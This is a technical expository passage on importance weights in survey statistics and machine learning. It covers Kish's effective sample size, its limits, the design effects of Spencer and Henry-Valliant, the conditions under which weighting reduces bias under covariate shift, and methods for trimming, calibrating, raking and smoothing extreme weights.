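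The second moment can also be infinite. In one experiment, Cortes and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data that were more tightly clustered than the target population. When the training data had 0.75 times the target's spread, weighted training worked fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. Both results fit the theory, in which d₂ is finite only if the ratio of the spreads is above about 0.71. Below that value, a few examples from the edge of the training data get very large weights and determine which classifier is chosen.

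An effective sample size calculated from the data can miss this danger. Suppose a group makes up one in 10,000 training examples but half of the target population. A training set of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no one from that group. All the weights in such a set would be equal, so Kish's formula would give 10,000, even though n / d₂ is 4. The formula measures how uneven the observed weights are, so the analyst has to check separately whether the sample covers the target population.

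### What the effective sample size leaves out

Kish's formula doesn't measure bias. In *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, Little and Vartivarian point out that the formula approximates the increase in variance when surveys are weighted to correct for nonresponse, but that the main reason for weighting is to reduce bias. In the single-number model from the first section, suppose values within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Full weighting then has an expected squared error of 1/784, or 0.0013. Unweighted training has a variance of only 0.0001, but its bias of 0.48 raises its expected squared error to 0.23. The reduction in bias therefore far outweighs the increase in variance here, even with a design effect of 12.8. It would not if the two groups had nearly the same average, because there would be little bias to remove.

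The derivation also assumed that every value has the same variance, whatever its weight. The error rates in the running example, 30% for rare cases and 5% for common ones, break this assumption. The error rate in the target population is 17.5%, so the variance for a single case is 0.175 × 0.825, or 0.144. Dividing by 784 suggests a standard error of 1.36 percentage points. Adding up the variances of the two groups gives the correct figure:

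0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 200 + 0.5² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 9,800 = 0.00026,

which corresponds to a standard error of 1.62 points. The sample is really worth about 547 equally weighted cases. Kish's figure is too optimistic here because mistakes vary most in the group with the large weights, and this may well be common, since people tend to upweight groups on which a model does badly.

The figure can also be too pessimistic. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, notes that the usual justification for it requires weights that are uncorrelated with the outcome, so the formula is on its firmest ground where there is least reason to weight. For an estimated population total, Spencer derived a version that allows for a correlation:

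design effect ≈ (1 − ρ²) × (1 + CV²) + (α / σ)² × CV².

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcome and the probability of selection, σ is the outcome's standard deviation, and α is the intercept of a straight line that predicts the outcome from that probability. If ρ is zero and α is small compared with σ, the result is close to Kish's. If the outcome is exactly proportional to the probability of selection, ρ is 1 and α is 0, so the design effect is zero. Basu's circus statistician would have had this result by giving each elephant a chance of selection proportional to its weight, because the estimate for the herd would then have been right whichever elephant was drawn. Kish's formula can't reflect such a gain, because 1 + CV² is never below 1.

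The effective sample size is also limited because it gives one figure per dataset, whatever the analyst wants to estimate. The 784 in the running example applies to an average over the whole target population. For an average within one group, the effective sample size is 200 for the rare group and 9,800 for the common group, because weights are equal inside each group. A model with a separate parameter for each group's average would give the same estimates with or without weights, so weighting would not reduce their precision. For a large model, the effective sample size is more useful as a warning that the result may depend on few examples, since it cannot predict the variance of any particular output.

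### A design effect for calibrated weights

Survey offices often calibrate their weights, adjusting them so that weighted totals match known population totals, such as the number of people in each age group. Calibration can make the weights more uneven, which raises Kish's figure even if calibration has made the estimate more precise. Henry and Valliant (2015), in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, proposed a measure that doesn't rise merely because the weights vary.

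Calibration improves precision because the known totals already account for part of the outcome. If a charity's expenses closely follow its revenue, and the total revenue of all charities is known, then the sample only has to estimate what revenue leaves unexplained. The measure, which Henry and Valliant had presented at a conference in 2013, begins by predicting the outcome from the calibration variables and subtracting the part they account for. Without some additional terms for correlation, it is

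design effect ≈ (1 + CV²) × (variance of the remainder) / (variance of the outcome).

If the variables explain 90% of the outcome's variance and CV² is 0.3, this gives 1.3 × 0.1, or 0.13, whereas Kish's formula gives 1.3. If the variables explain nothing, both give 1.3. The full measure adds terms for any correlation between the weights and the part of the outcome the variables don't explain.

Henry and Valliant tested it on US tax returns from non-profit organisations. They removed very small organisations and those that were certain to be included in the original survey, then copied and slightly altered the remaining 8,914 returns to create a population of 50,000 with known totals. They drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000), giving organisations with more assets a higher chance of selection. They calibrated the weights to the number of organisations, their total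 assets and their total revenue, then estimated total liabilities, which are only moderately related to those variables, and total expenses, which have a correlation of 0.99 with revenue.

| | Total liabilities | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual design effect across the samples | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Kish's measure (from its reported bias) | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |
| Error of the full new measure | −6% to +0.2% | +8% to +25% |
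| Error without the correlation terms | +83% to +98% | +109% to +130% |

Compared with a simple random sample of the same size, the combination of sampling and calibration reduced the variance by more than half for liabilities and by about 98% for expenses. Kish's measure wrongly indicated that the weights had made the estimates about 30% more variable. The new measure had larger percentage errors for expenses, but they matter little because the quantity is so small. An error of 12.9% at a sample size of 500 was a difference of 0.003. Without the correlation terms, the new measure was roughly twice as high as it should have been.

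These data suit the new measure unusually well, because few datasets have a known total that predicts the outcome almost perfectly. In a second test, Henry and Valliant estimated how many of 21,588 people received Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. They drew simple random samples and calibrated them to 15 groups defined by age and ethnicity. Calibration helped only modestly, with actual design effects of 0.91 for samples of 500 and 0.88 for samples of 1,000. Kish's measure was 6% to 18% too high, depending on how they calculated the true value, while the full new measure was within 5% of that value.

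Kish's figure requires only the weights, but the more accurate new measure also requires the calibration variables and the observed outcomes. Its value differs for each outcome. The R function *deff*, by Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, calculates the Kish, Spencer and Henry-Valliant versions, so an analyst who has already collected the outcomes can compare all three.

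## Checking whether weights are needed at all

A large design effect is worth accepting only if the weights remove more error than they add. Weights can remove bias only if the groups differ in what the model has to learn and the model cannot represent that difference.

### Whether the groups predict the outcome

Little and Vartivarian worked out the first part of this condition for surveys in which some people do not respond. The statistician sorts everyone in the sample into cells using something known about all of them, such as their age, and weights each respondent by the inverse of the response rate in their cell. With the weights scaled to average 1, and ignoring chance variation, they move the estimated mean by

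Σ (cell's share of respondents) × (cell's weight − 1) × (cell's mean − mean of all respondents).

This is zero if every cell has the same response rate, because all the weights are then 1. It is also zero if every cell has the same mean outcome. A variable therefore has to predict both response and the outcome before weighting on it can remove bias. The effect on variance follows a different pattern:

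| | Cells hardly predict the outcome | Cells predict the outcome well |
|---|---|---|
| **Cells hardly predict response** | No effect on bias or variance | No effect on bias, lower variance |
| **Cells predict response well** | No effect on bias, higher variance | Lower bias, lower variance |

In the bottom left cell, the weights are very uneven, but the groups they rebalance all have the same average outcome. Weighting therefore raises the variance, as Kish's formula predicts, with no benefit.

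The lower variance on the right comes from correcting chance imbalances in the sample. Suppose young and old people each make up half of a sample and are equally likely to respond, but 55% of the respondents happen to be young. If age predicts the outcome, the unweighted mean is too close to the young people's average. Weights calculated from the actual response rates correct this. Kish's formula treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out this reduction in variance. The reduction is small when a group is rare. In the running example, with group averages of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group, chance variation in the rare group's share adds only 2% to the variance of the unweighted mean, which is trivial compared with a design effect of 12.8.

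Little and Vartivarian tested the table by simulation, with ten cells and samples of 400 and 2,000 people. They drew 1,000 samples for each setting. The true mean was 26.4, and these were the typical errors (root mean squared errors) when 52% of people responded:

| Link with response | Link with outcome | Unweighted, 400 | Weighted, 400 | Unweighted, 2,000 | Weighted, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
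| Strong | Strong | 7.02 | 1.06 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Weak | Strong | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Strong | None | 1.07 | 1.66 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Weak | None | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the first row, five times as much data did not reduce the unweighted mean's error, because nearly all of that error was bias. In the third row, weighting raised the error by about 50% at both sample sizes.

Weighting tends to lower variance in the bottom-right case of the first table, but it doesn't always. In the simulation's first row, response rates ran from 6% in the lowest cell to 98% in the highest, so a few respondents had very large weights. With bias removed from the reported errors, the standard deviation for samples of 400 was 0.98 without weights and 1.06 with them. When response rates ran from 30% to 75%, weighting reduced the standard deviation from 0.98 to 0.82. Little and Vartivarian advise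 choosing weighting variables mainly for how well they predict the outcome, and only secondarily for how well they predict response.

A similar result holds in machine learning. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case with several independent inputs, only one of which affects the label. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training, and the model predicts the same probability for everyone. If the average of an irrelevant input moves from 0.5 to 0.65 in the target population, weighting for that change multiplies the model's excess loss by 1.27 in large samples. Ten such inputs would multiply it by about 11. The factor of 1.27 is the second moment of the weights for that input, which is the same as the design effect. But ignoring a shift in the relevant input leaves an error that no amount of training data removes.

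Jiao and colleagues therefore first train a network to summarise the inputs, keeping what predicts the label, then calculate the weights from that summary. On six datasets, accuracy was 0.6 to 9.5 points higher with these weights than with weights calculated from all the original inputs, using the same summary in both cases. The experiments used softened weights, so they do not test the theorem directly.

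### A straight line fitted to curved data

The second part of the condition is about the model. Suppose the input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for common cases and between 1 and 2 for rare ones, and the outcome is x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. As before, rare cases make up 2% of the training data and half of the target population.

A straight line cannot fit the curve everywhere, so a better fit at some values of x means a worse fit at others. With plenty of data, unweighted training gives the line −0.26 + 1.22x, which predicts 2.2 at x = 2, where the true average is 4. Full weighting gives −0.67 + 2x, which predicts 3.3 there. In the target population, the mean squared error, excluding unavoidable noise, is 0.43 for the unweighted line and 0.09 for the weighted one.

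With an x² term added to the model, the same curve fits both groups, so there is no compromise between them for the weights to change. With 10,000 training examples, the expected error beyond the noise is about 0.0023 without weights and 0.0038 with them, so weighting makes the error about 70% larger. Adding the missing term reduces the error far more than weighting the straight line does, since the unweighted curve's error is about 1/40 of the weighted line's.

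Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that unweighted maximum likelihood is asymptotically the best choice under covariate shift if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of outcomes at every input. Otherwise, the best weights in large samples are the importance weights. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between no weighting and full importance weighting.

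*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument that weighted and unweighted training approach the same parameters if some set of parameters gives the true distribution at every input. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. At any single input, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. Parameters that achieve this at every input therefore also have the lowest average loss over any mix of inputs, weighted or unweighted. The choice between the two methods then depends on variance.

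Shimodaira compared only weighting schemes, and only in very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to every possible method. Under fairly general conditions, and once the sample is large enough, no method can reduce the worst-case error of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the importance weights have no upper limit. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that weighted training can be optimal.

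Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately correctly specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, object that misspecification also occurs in flexible models, which may then still need weights. (Neural networks that fit all their training data raise a separate problem, because the effect of weights can fade as training continues.)

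A simulation by Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, suggests that a model's flexibility helps only where there are enough examples to learn from. They used Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small decision trees and can approximate almost any curve. Each training set had 200 examples, and they varied the share drawn to have inputs typical of the target population. When that share was a half or a quarter, the unweighted model had the lower average error. When it was zero, the weighted model did better, although both models had larger errors than before. The simulation used 40 datasets per setting and a single outcome function, so it cannot show in general how small the share must be before weighting helps.

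Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues also trained the model on 5,675 Flemish students to predict the financial literacy of 3,976 students in Wallonia, who had not been tested on it. Weighting made little difference to the model's performance. They suggest that the shift between the regions may have been small. But the two groups differed significantly in maths scores, reading scores and socioeconomic status, so the unweighted model may instead have already learned how these inputs relate to the outcome.

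### How the examples were selected

A model with the right inputs may still need weights if the outcome affected which cases entered the training data. *What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) explains this point for economists.

Suppose a survey samples some US states more heavily than others. A correctly specified regression that includes each person's state does not need weights, because within a state the chance of selection is unrelated to the outcome. Weights could make its estimates less precise. But if the survey samples poor households more heavily and the regression predicts earnings, people with the same inputs have different chances of selection depending on what they earn. The unweighted regression is then biased even if it is correctly specified.

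The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a US survey that began in 1968, oversampled low-income households. Solon and colleagues used it to estimate black men's earnings as a percentage of those of white men with the same schooling and potential work experience. They got 71% without weights and 77% with them. The case for weights is even clearer when estimating a simple population average. In the same survey, the estimated 1967 poverty rate was 26% without weights and 12% with them, while the official figure was 13%.

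Weights do not make up for a missing term in the model, however. Solon and colleagues give formulas for a regression that assumes an input has the same effect in urban and rural areas when it does not. Suppose the effect is 1 in rural areas and 2 in urban areas, half the population lives in each, and the input's variance is four times as large in urban areas. The average effect is 1.5, but the weighted regression gives 1.8 because least squares gives more influence to people with extreme inputs. If only 20% of the sample were urban, the unweighted regression would happen to give exactly 1.5, and weighting would make the answer worse. Letting the effect differ between urban and rural areas would recover both effects.

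### Comparing weighted and unweighted fits

Since a correctly specified model gives the same answer with or without weights in large samples, a clear difference between the two fits is a warning. William DuMouchel and Greg Duncan proposed using this as a test in 1983. For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

(weighted estimate − unweighted estimate) / √(weighted variance − unweighted variance).

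Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to come from chance alone. Subtracting the variances is valid if the unweighted estimate is the most precise one available when the model is right. The econometrician Jerry Hausman based a family of tests on this principle. In the curved-data example, the two slopes differ by 0.78 and the denominator is about 0.05, so the test would almost certainly detect the problem. Once the model includes x², any remaining difference between the fits is due to chance.

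DuMouchel and Duncan's test for linear regression adds the weight, and its product with each input, to the unweighted model and checks whether these extra terms improve the fit. With two groups there are only two weights, so the extra terms give the rare group its own intercept and slopes, and the test checks whether the groups need different models. For a model with no standard formulas for such a test, an analyst can resample the training data many times, fit the weighted and unweighted versions to each resample, and see how much the difference between their predictions varies.

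A significant difference between weighted and unweighted estimates does not show why they differ. Solon and colleagues discuss studies of whether US laws allowing one spouse to divorce without the other's consent raised divorce rates. In one specification, weighting states by population greatly changed the estimates. Removing California brought the weighted estimates closer to the unweighted ones, perhaps because the laws had different effects in different states. When the model used the logarithm of the divorce rate instead, the two sets of estimates were similar. Solon and colleagues recommend reporting both fits and treating a large gap as a reason to re-examine the model.

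A small gap between the weighted and unweighted estimates is harder to interpret when the rare group is small. In the single-number model, this gap is 0.48 times the difference between the groups' averages. With 200 rare examples and a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the estimated difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.071. If the true difference is 0.1, the test would miss it about 70% of the time. Full weighting would still have a lower expected squared error than unweighted training (0.0013 against 0.0024), so dropping the weights after a null result would usually be the wrong choice.

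In this model, full weighting has the lower expected error when the true difference between the groups exceeds one standard error, but the usual test requires an estimated difference of about two standard errors. With 20 rare examples among 1,000, the true difference would have to be 0.63 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A confidence interval is more informative than "not significant" because it shows how much bias is still compatible with the data.

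Little and Vartivarian's simulation included a similar rule, which chose whichever mean, weighted or unweighted, had the smaller estimated error. It had the best overall record. But where the cells strongly predicted response and did not predict the outcome, its typical error in samples of 400 was 1.41, compared with 1.07 for never weighting and 1.66 for always weighting. The rule often chose wrongly because a single sample contains little information about which mean is better. Weights can also be applied partially, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best strength of weighting depends on the size of the shift, the noise and the degree of misspecification.

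### Missing people who differ from those in the sample

Weighted and unweighted fits can also agree because both are wrong in the same way. As Gelman observed about the 2016 poll, weights cannot make the sampled members of a group typical of those who weren't sampled. Suppose half of the rare group never appears in the training data, and that half has an average outcome of 0.6, compared with 1 for the half that does appear. The true average for the target population is then 0.4, but the fully weighted estimate still centres on 0.5.

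Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, measured this problem in three surveys that asked US adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared the weighted results with vaccination counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
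|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per week or wave | about 250,000 | about 75,000 | about 1,000 |
| Design effect | 1.4 to 1.5 | 4.4 to 4.8 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Error by mid-May 2021 (percentage points) | 17 | 14 | 4.2 |

With a design effect of 1.5, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of about 167,000 by Kish's formula, which implies a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. Bradley and colleagues instead calculated a bias-adjusted effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error:

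bias-adjusted size = [n_w / (N − n_w)] × [1 / ρ²].

Here n_w is Kish's effective sample size, N is the population size, and ρ² is the expected squared correlation, across the population, between a person's outcome and their weight in the survey (zero for people who did not answer). Estimating ρ² from the observed error of one survey simplifies the formula to the variance of the outcome divided by the squared error. With about half of adults vaccinated, the variance is 0.25, and an error of 17 points gives 0.25 / 0.17², or about 9. Bradley and colleagues report a figure below 10 for the Facebook survey in April 2021.

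In a population of 255 million adults, an error of 17 points corresponds to a correlation ρ of only about 0.009. Sampling noise would hide the effect of such a correlation in a small survey, but with 250,000 responses there is very little noise.

Some of the bias came from groups that the weights did not cover. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and adults with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample in late March, compared with 39% of the population. Vaccination rates by education from the Household Pulse suggest that correcting this would have lowered the Facebook estimate by about 3 points, when its error was about 11 points.

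The Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, but it still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May. Its respondents must have differed from other people of the same education and race, unless they misreported their vaccinations. Bradley and colleagues suggest political views and rural residence as possible reasons. They also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, and found that it overestimated vaccination by 2 points. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting. Axios-Ipsos drew its panel from postal addresses and gave internet access to members who had none.

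A small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. The bias-adjusted sample size can be calculated only with a reliable benchmark, and it can look very large for a survey whose errors happen to cancel out.

Without a benchmark, an analyst can still ask how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (Wainstein and Hazlett, 2026) provides a method for weighted regressions that estimate a treatment effect. The bias from omitting a variable depends on how much that variable explains of the remaining weighted variation in the treatment and in the outcome. The analyst can compare the amounts needed to overturn a result with the amounts that a measured variable, such as age, explains.

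## Trimming and calibrating extreme weights

Weighting can be worthwhile overall even when a few weights are too large to trust. In the 2005–2006 round of NHANES, the US health survey, weights for 10,348 people ranged from 1,225 to 152,162, so one person could count 124 times as much as another. Henry (2011), in *Weight Adjustment Methods and Their Impact on Sample-Based Inference*, attributes such variation to deliberate oversampling, later adjustments for nonresponse, and sometimes errors. In one business survey, units wrongly recorded as small had weights so large that they made up 20% to 30% of an estimated total.

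Survey statisticians have two standard ways to handle extreme weights. Trimming caps the largest weights, which reduces variance but introduces some bias. Calibration adjusts the weights so that weighted totals match known population totals, and it can also keep the weights within bounds.

### Choosing a cap

The simplest cap is a fixed number or a fixed multiple of the average weight. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (Schnell and Klingwort, 2023) used a maximum of 10 and described trimming as normal survey practice.

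Other rules derive the cap from the distribution of the weights. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, compared three kinds:

- The median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
- A rule from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US school-testing programme. No squared weight may exceed ten times the average squared weight. The statistician trims, recalculates the average and repeats until no weight breaks the rule.
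- A rule that fits a theoretical distribution to the weights and trims any weight with less than a 1% chance of occurring under it.

These rules look for outliers, and they work badly when a whole group has the same large weight. In the running example, with its weights of 25 and 0.51, the rules give these results if the common examples receive whatever weight the cap removes:

| Rule | Weight of a rare example | Rare group's share of the total weight |
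|---|---|---|
| No cap | 25 | 50% |
| Distribution rule, first round | 6.5 | 13% |
| NAEP rule, repeated until it settles | 3.3 | 6.7% |
| Three times the average weight | 3 | 6% |
| Median plus five interquartile ranges | 1 | 2% |

The last rule removes the weighting altogether. Since 98% of the weights are identical, the interquartile range is zero and the cap equals the weight of a common example.

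None of these rules uses the outcome, so none can tell whether the bias is worth accepting. A rule that does use it chooses the cap with the smallest estimated mean squared error. For each candidate cap, the statistician calculates the trimmed estimate T and the fully weighted estimate F, and then

estimated squared error of T = (T − F)² − Var(F) + 2 Cov(F, T).

Because F is unbiased, the expected difference between T and F is the bias of T. The expected value of (T − F)² is therefore the squared bias of T plus Var(T) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(F, T). Subtracting Var(F) and adding 2 Cov(F, T) leaves the squared bias plus Var(T), which is the mean squared error of T.

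The chosen cap then depends on the sample, which adds some variability. *weightflow* (Ferreira, 2026) describes R software that offers this rule and repeats the whole weighting procedure, including the trimming, on each resampled dataset. Treating the final weights as fixed would make the standard errors too small.

### Where the removed weight goes

After trimming, the usual practice is to multiply all the weights below the cap by a common factor so that the total weight stays the same. Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017) note in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* that analysts often skip this step. With group weights, whether to rescale matters a lot.

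Capping the weight of the 200 rare examples at 10 instead of 25 removes 3,000 from the total weight. If that weight is discarded, the rare group has 2,000 of the remaining 7,000, so its share falls from 50% to 28.6%, and the effective sample size rises from 784 to about 2,173. If it is instead redistributed to the common examples, their weights rise to 0.82, the rare share falls to 20% and the effective sample size rises to 3,769. Redistribution therefore makes the same cap a considerably stronger trim.

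Whether the trim pays depends on how different the groups are. Suppose the aim is to estimate the target population's mean, values within each group have a standard deviation of 1, and the group means differ by δ. Without redistribution, a cap of 10 introduces a bias of (0.5 − 0.286) × δ, or 0.214δ, and lowers the variance from 1/784 to 1/2,173. The expected squared error falls if

(0.214δ)² < 1/784 − 1/2,173,

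which means that δ must be below about 0.13. The same calculation for other caps gives:

| Cap on the rare weight | Rare group's share | Effective sample size | Trimming pays if the means differ by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.4% | 981 | 0.29 standard deviations |
| 10 | 28.6% | 2,173 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 4,768 | 0.10 |

Light trimming is fairly safe, because lowering the full weight slightly reduces the variance more than it increases the squared bias. Heavy trimming helps only if the groups have nearly equal means. With group means of 0 and 1, capping the weight at 10 would raise the expected squared error from 0.0013 to 0.046.

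Capping group weights implicitly changes the target population. Only the ratio between the weights affects training, so weights of 10 and 0.51 give the same model as full weighting for a population in which the rare group makes up 28.6% of cases. There may be good reasons to accept that population, but it is better to choose it explicitly than to get it as a side effect of an arbitrary cap.

Trimming is easier to defend when weights vary within a group. Suppose the rare examples had weights from 5 to 100 because a model had estimated each one's chance of selection. The analyst could cap the weights at 40 and give the excess to rare examples below the cap, which would keep the group's share at 50%. This is impossible in the running example because every rare example is over the cap.

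### Judging a cap on several outcomes

A survey usually has one set of weights and many outcomes, and a cap that improves the estimate for one outcome may worsen it for another. Haziza and Beaumont simulated a population of 1,000 with nine outcomes, whose correlations with the chance of selection ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and drew 10,000 samples of 50. Dropping the weights entirely, the most extreme trim, gave a lower mean squared error when the correlation was below 0.4. The full weights did better at correlations of 0.5 and above, and their error was about 15% lower at 0.9.

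Potter and Zheng found a similar pattern with real data and mild trimming. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 US census tracts, with each tract's chance of selection proportional to its population. The rules trimmed at most 12 weights per sample and lowered the average design effect from 1.35 to about 1.22. Trimming reduced both variance and mean squared error for the three outcomes that were weakly correlated with the weights. It tended to increase the variance for counts of residents aged 45 to 64, whose correlation with the weights was −0.67. A tract with few residents has a large weight but a small count, so the two partly offset each other in the total, and trimming disturbs this balance.

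Little, Lewitzky and Heeringa (1997) assessed the weights of the National Comorbidity Survey, which measured how common psychiatric disorders were in the US in 1990–1992. The weights changed the estimated prevalences only modestly but, unless trimmed, greatly increased their variance. Little and colleagues concluded that the trimmed and post-stratified weights appeared to work well, and they advised similar surveys to monitor the added variance carefully.

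A decade later, Kessler and Berglund (2004) tested trimming on the follow-up survey of 9,282 people. They levelled out the weights of the top and bottom 1% of respondents, then of 2%, and so on up to 10%, and averaged the estimated errors over ten prevalence estimates. The variance never fell by more than 2.5%, while the squared bias reached about 14% of the original error. Mean squared error rose by 1.3% to 14.4%, depending on the level of trimming, so they did not trim the final weights.

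The two results are compatible. Kessler and Berglund had already limited the weights at earlier stages, for example by treating all households with three or more eligible adults alike, so less variance remained to remove. Some weights were also related to the outcomes. People living alone were over-represented in the sample and had higher rates of several disorders, and the weights were partly meant to correct for that over-representation.

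### Matching known totals

Calibration starts from information about the population instead of from the size of the weights. Its simplest form is post-stratification. The statistician sorts the sample into cells, such as age groups, and multiplies the weights in each cell by

known population count / weighted sample count.

With several variables, this requires the count for every combination of their categories. Often only the totals for each variable are available, and raking uses those. It adjusts the weights to match the first variable's totals, then the next variable's, and so on, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

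Suppose that 150 of the 200 rare examples come from urban areas and 50 from rural ones, while the common examples divide evenly, 4,900 in each. In the target population, half of all cases are rare and half are urban, but nobody knows how many are both. Scaled to a total of 10,000, the weighted counts change as follows:

| Step | Rare, urban | Rare, rural | Common, urban | Common, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
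| Start | 150 | 50 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Match groups | 3,750 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Match areas | 3,000 | 1,667 | 2,000 | 3,333 |
| Match groups | 3,214 | 1,786 | 1,875 | 3,125 |
| Match areas | 3,158 | 1,818 | 1,842 | 3,182 |
| Final result | 3,170 | 1,830 | 1,830 | 3,170 |

Dividing the final counts by the original ones gives a weight of 21.1 for each rare urban example and 36.6 for each rare rural one. The effective sample size is about 731, slightly below the 784 that group weights alone would give.

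Raking preserves the sample's association between the variables, so after weighting, rare examples still have three times the odds of being urban that common ones have. If rarity and area were unrelated in the target population, the true rare rural share would be 25%, not the 18.3% that raking produces. Post-stratifying on the true joint shares would give each rare rural example a weight of 50 and reduce the effective sample size to about 591.

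Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal put these methods into a common framework in 1992. Write d for an example's starting weight, w for its new one and x for its matching variables. Calibration finds the weights that minimise

Σ d × G(w/d), subject to Σ w × x = the known totals,

where G measures how far a weight has moved and is zero when w equals d. One choice of G leads to raking. Squared distance, G = ½(w/d − 1)², leads to the linear method, in which the ratio w/d is a linear function of x.

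Haziza and Beaumont note that these methods agree in large samples, but this assumes that the starting weights are already nearly right, as they are in a well-designed survey. If we start from equal weights in the table above, the linear method gives rare urban examples a weight of 24.9 and rare rural ones 25.4, while raking gives them 21.1 and 36.6, even though both methods match the same totals.

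The linear method can also produce negative weights. If only 35% of the target population were urban, each common urban example would get a weight of −0.04. Survey users find such weights hard to interpret. They would be worse in training, because a negative weight rewards the model for getting the example wrong. Raking avoids negative weights, though its largest weights can be extreme.

A third option is to set bounds on w/d, such as 1/4 and 4. Tight bounds may leave no solution. In the running example, starting from equal weights, a limit of 4 would keep the rare group to at most 8% of the total, well short of the 50% target. The analyst then has to relax either the bound or the target. Trimming at 4 would still have produced weights, but with no sign that they missed the target.

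### How many totals to match

Matching a variable that predicts the outcome can lower the variance. For the linear method, Haziza and Beaumont write the calibrated estimate as

weighted estimate + B × (known total of x − weighted total of x),

where B is the slope from a weighted regression of the outcome on x. If the sample happens to contain too many people with high x, the second term lowers the estimate by the right amount. If x predicts the outcome perfectly, no error remains.

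Matching a variable that does not predict the outcome only adds variance, and the cost grows with the number of cells. For n examples in J cells of equal size in the population, post-stratification multiplies the variance of a mean by roughly

(1 − R²) × (1 + (J − 1)/n),

where R² is the fraction of the outcome's variance that the cells explain. Splitting the 200 rare examples into 20 cells adds about 10% to the variance of their mean, so the cells have to explain at least 9% of the outcome to be worth it. Fifty cells would have to explain about 20%, and it is more likely than not that at least one would be empty. The statistician would then have to merge cells.

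Kessler and Berglund reached this limit with seven matching variables: age, sex, ethnicity, education, marital status, region and type of area. Even with coarse categories, crossing all seven produced more cells than the survey had respondents. They therefore fitted a logistic regression to distinguish respondents from the national population, using the seven variables and their two-way combinations, and derived the weights from its predictions.

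Haziza and Beaumont describe two other remedies. One is to add matching variables one at a time and stop when the estimated mean squared error starts to rise, although the best set for one outcome may be poor for another. The other is ridge calibration, which sets a penalty for missing each total. For example, an analyst can require an exact match on the rare group's share but let a less important total be slightly off. Ferreira's software uses ridge calibration to make the weights steadier by allowing small deviations from the totals.

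Matching may leave some differences uncorrected, as with the vaccination surveys. Schnell and Klingwort commissioned the same health questionnaire from six survey providers and calibrated each sample to German census totals for region, municipality size, age, gender and education. The calibration reduced the differences between the surveys but did not eliminate them.

### Smoothing instead of capping

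A cap of 10 leaves a weight of 9 unchanged and reduces a weight of 11, regardless of the groups' outcomes. Elliott shows in *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming* that giving the highest-weight groups a common weight, equal to their average, produces the same estimate as a model in which those groups all have the same mean outcome. Trimming is therefore reasonable to the extent that the outcomes support the assumption of equal means.

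Elliott's weight pooling uses the data to decide how much to even out the weights, instead of fixing a cap in advance. It considers every way of merging groups with neighbouring weights (eight ways for four groups) and averages the resulting estimates, giving more influence to the merges that the data make more probable. The options range from full weighting, where no groups are merged, to no weighting, where all of them are.

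Weight smoothing, which Elliott developed with Roderick Little, avoids an all-or-nothing merger. In the basic version, it estimates each group's mean as

λ × (the group's own mean) + (1 − λ) × (the mean of the whole sample), with λ = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²).

Here n is the group's size, σ² is the variance within groups and τ² is the variance between the true group means. The less the groups differ, the further a small group's estimate moves towards the overall mean. In the running example with σ = 1, a τ of 0.1 gives the rare group a λ of 0.67, which has about the same effect as lowering its weight from 25 to 17. A τ of 0.5 gives a λ of 0.98, which has about the same effect as lowering the weight to 24.5.

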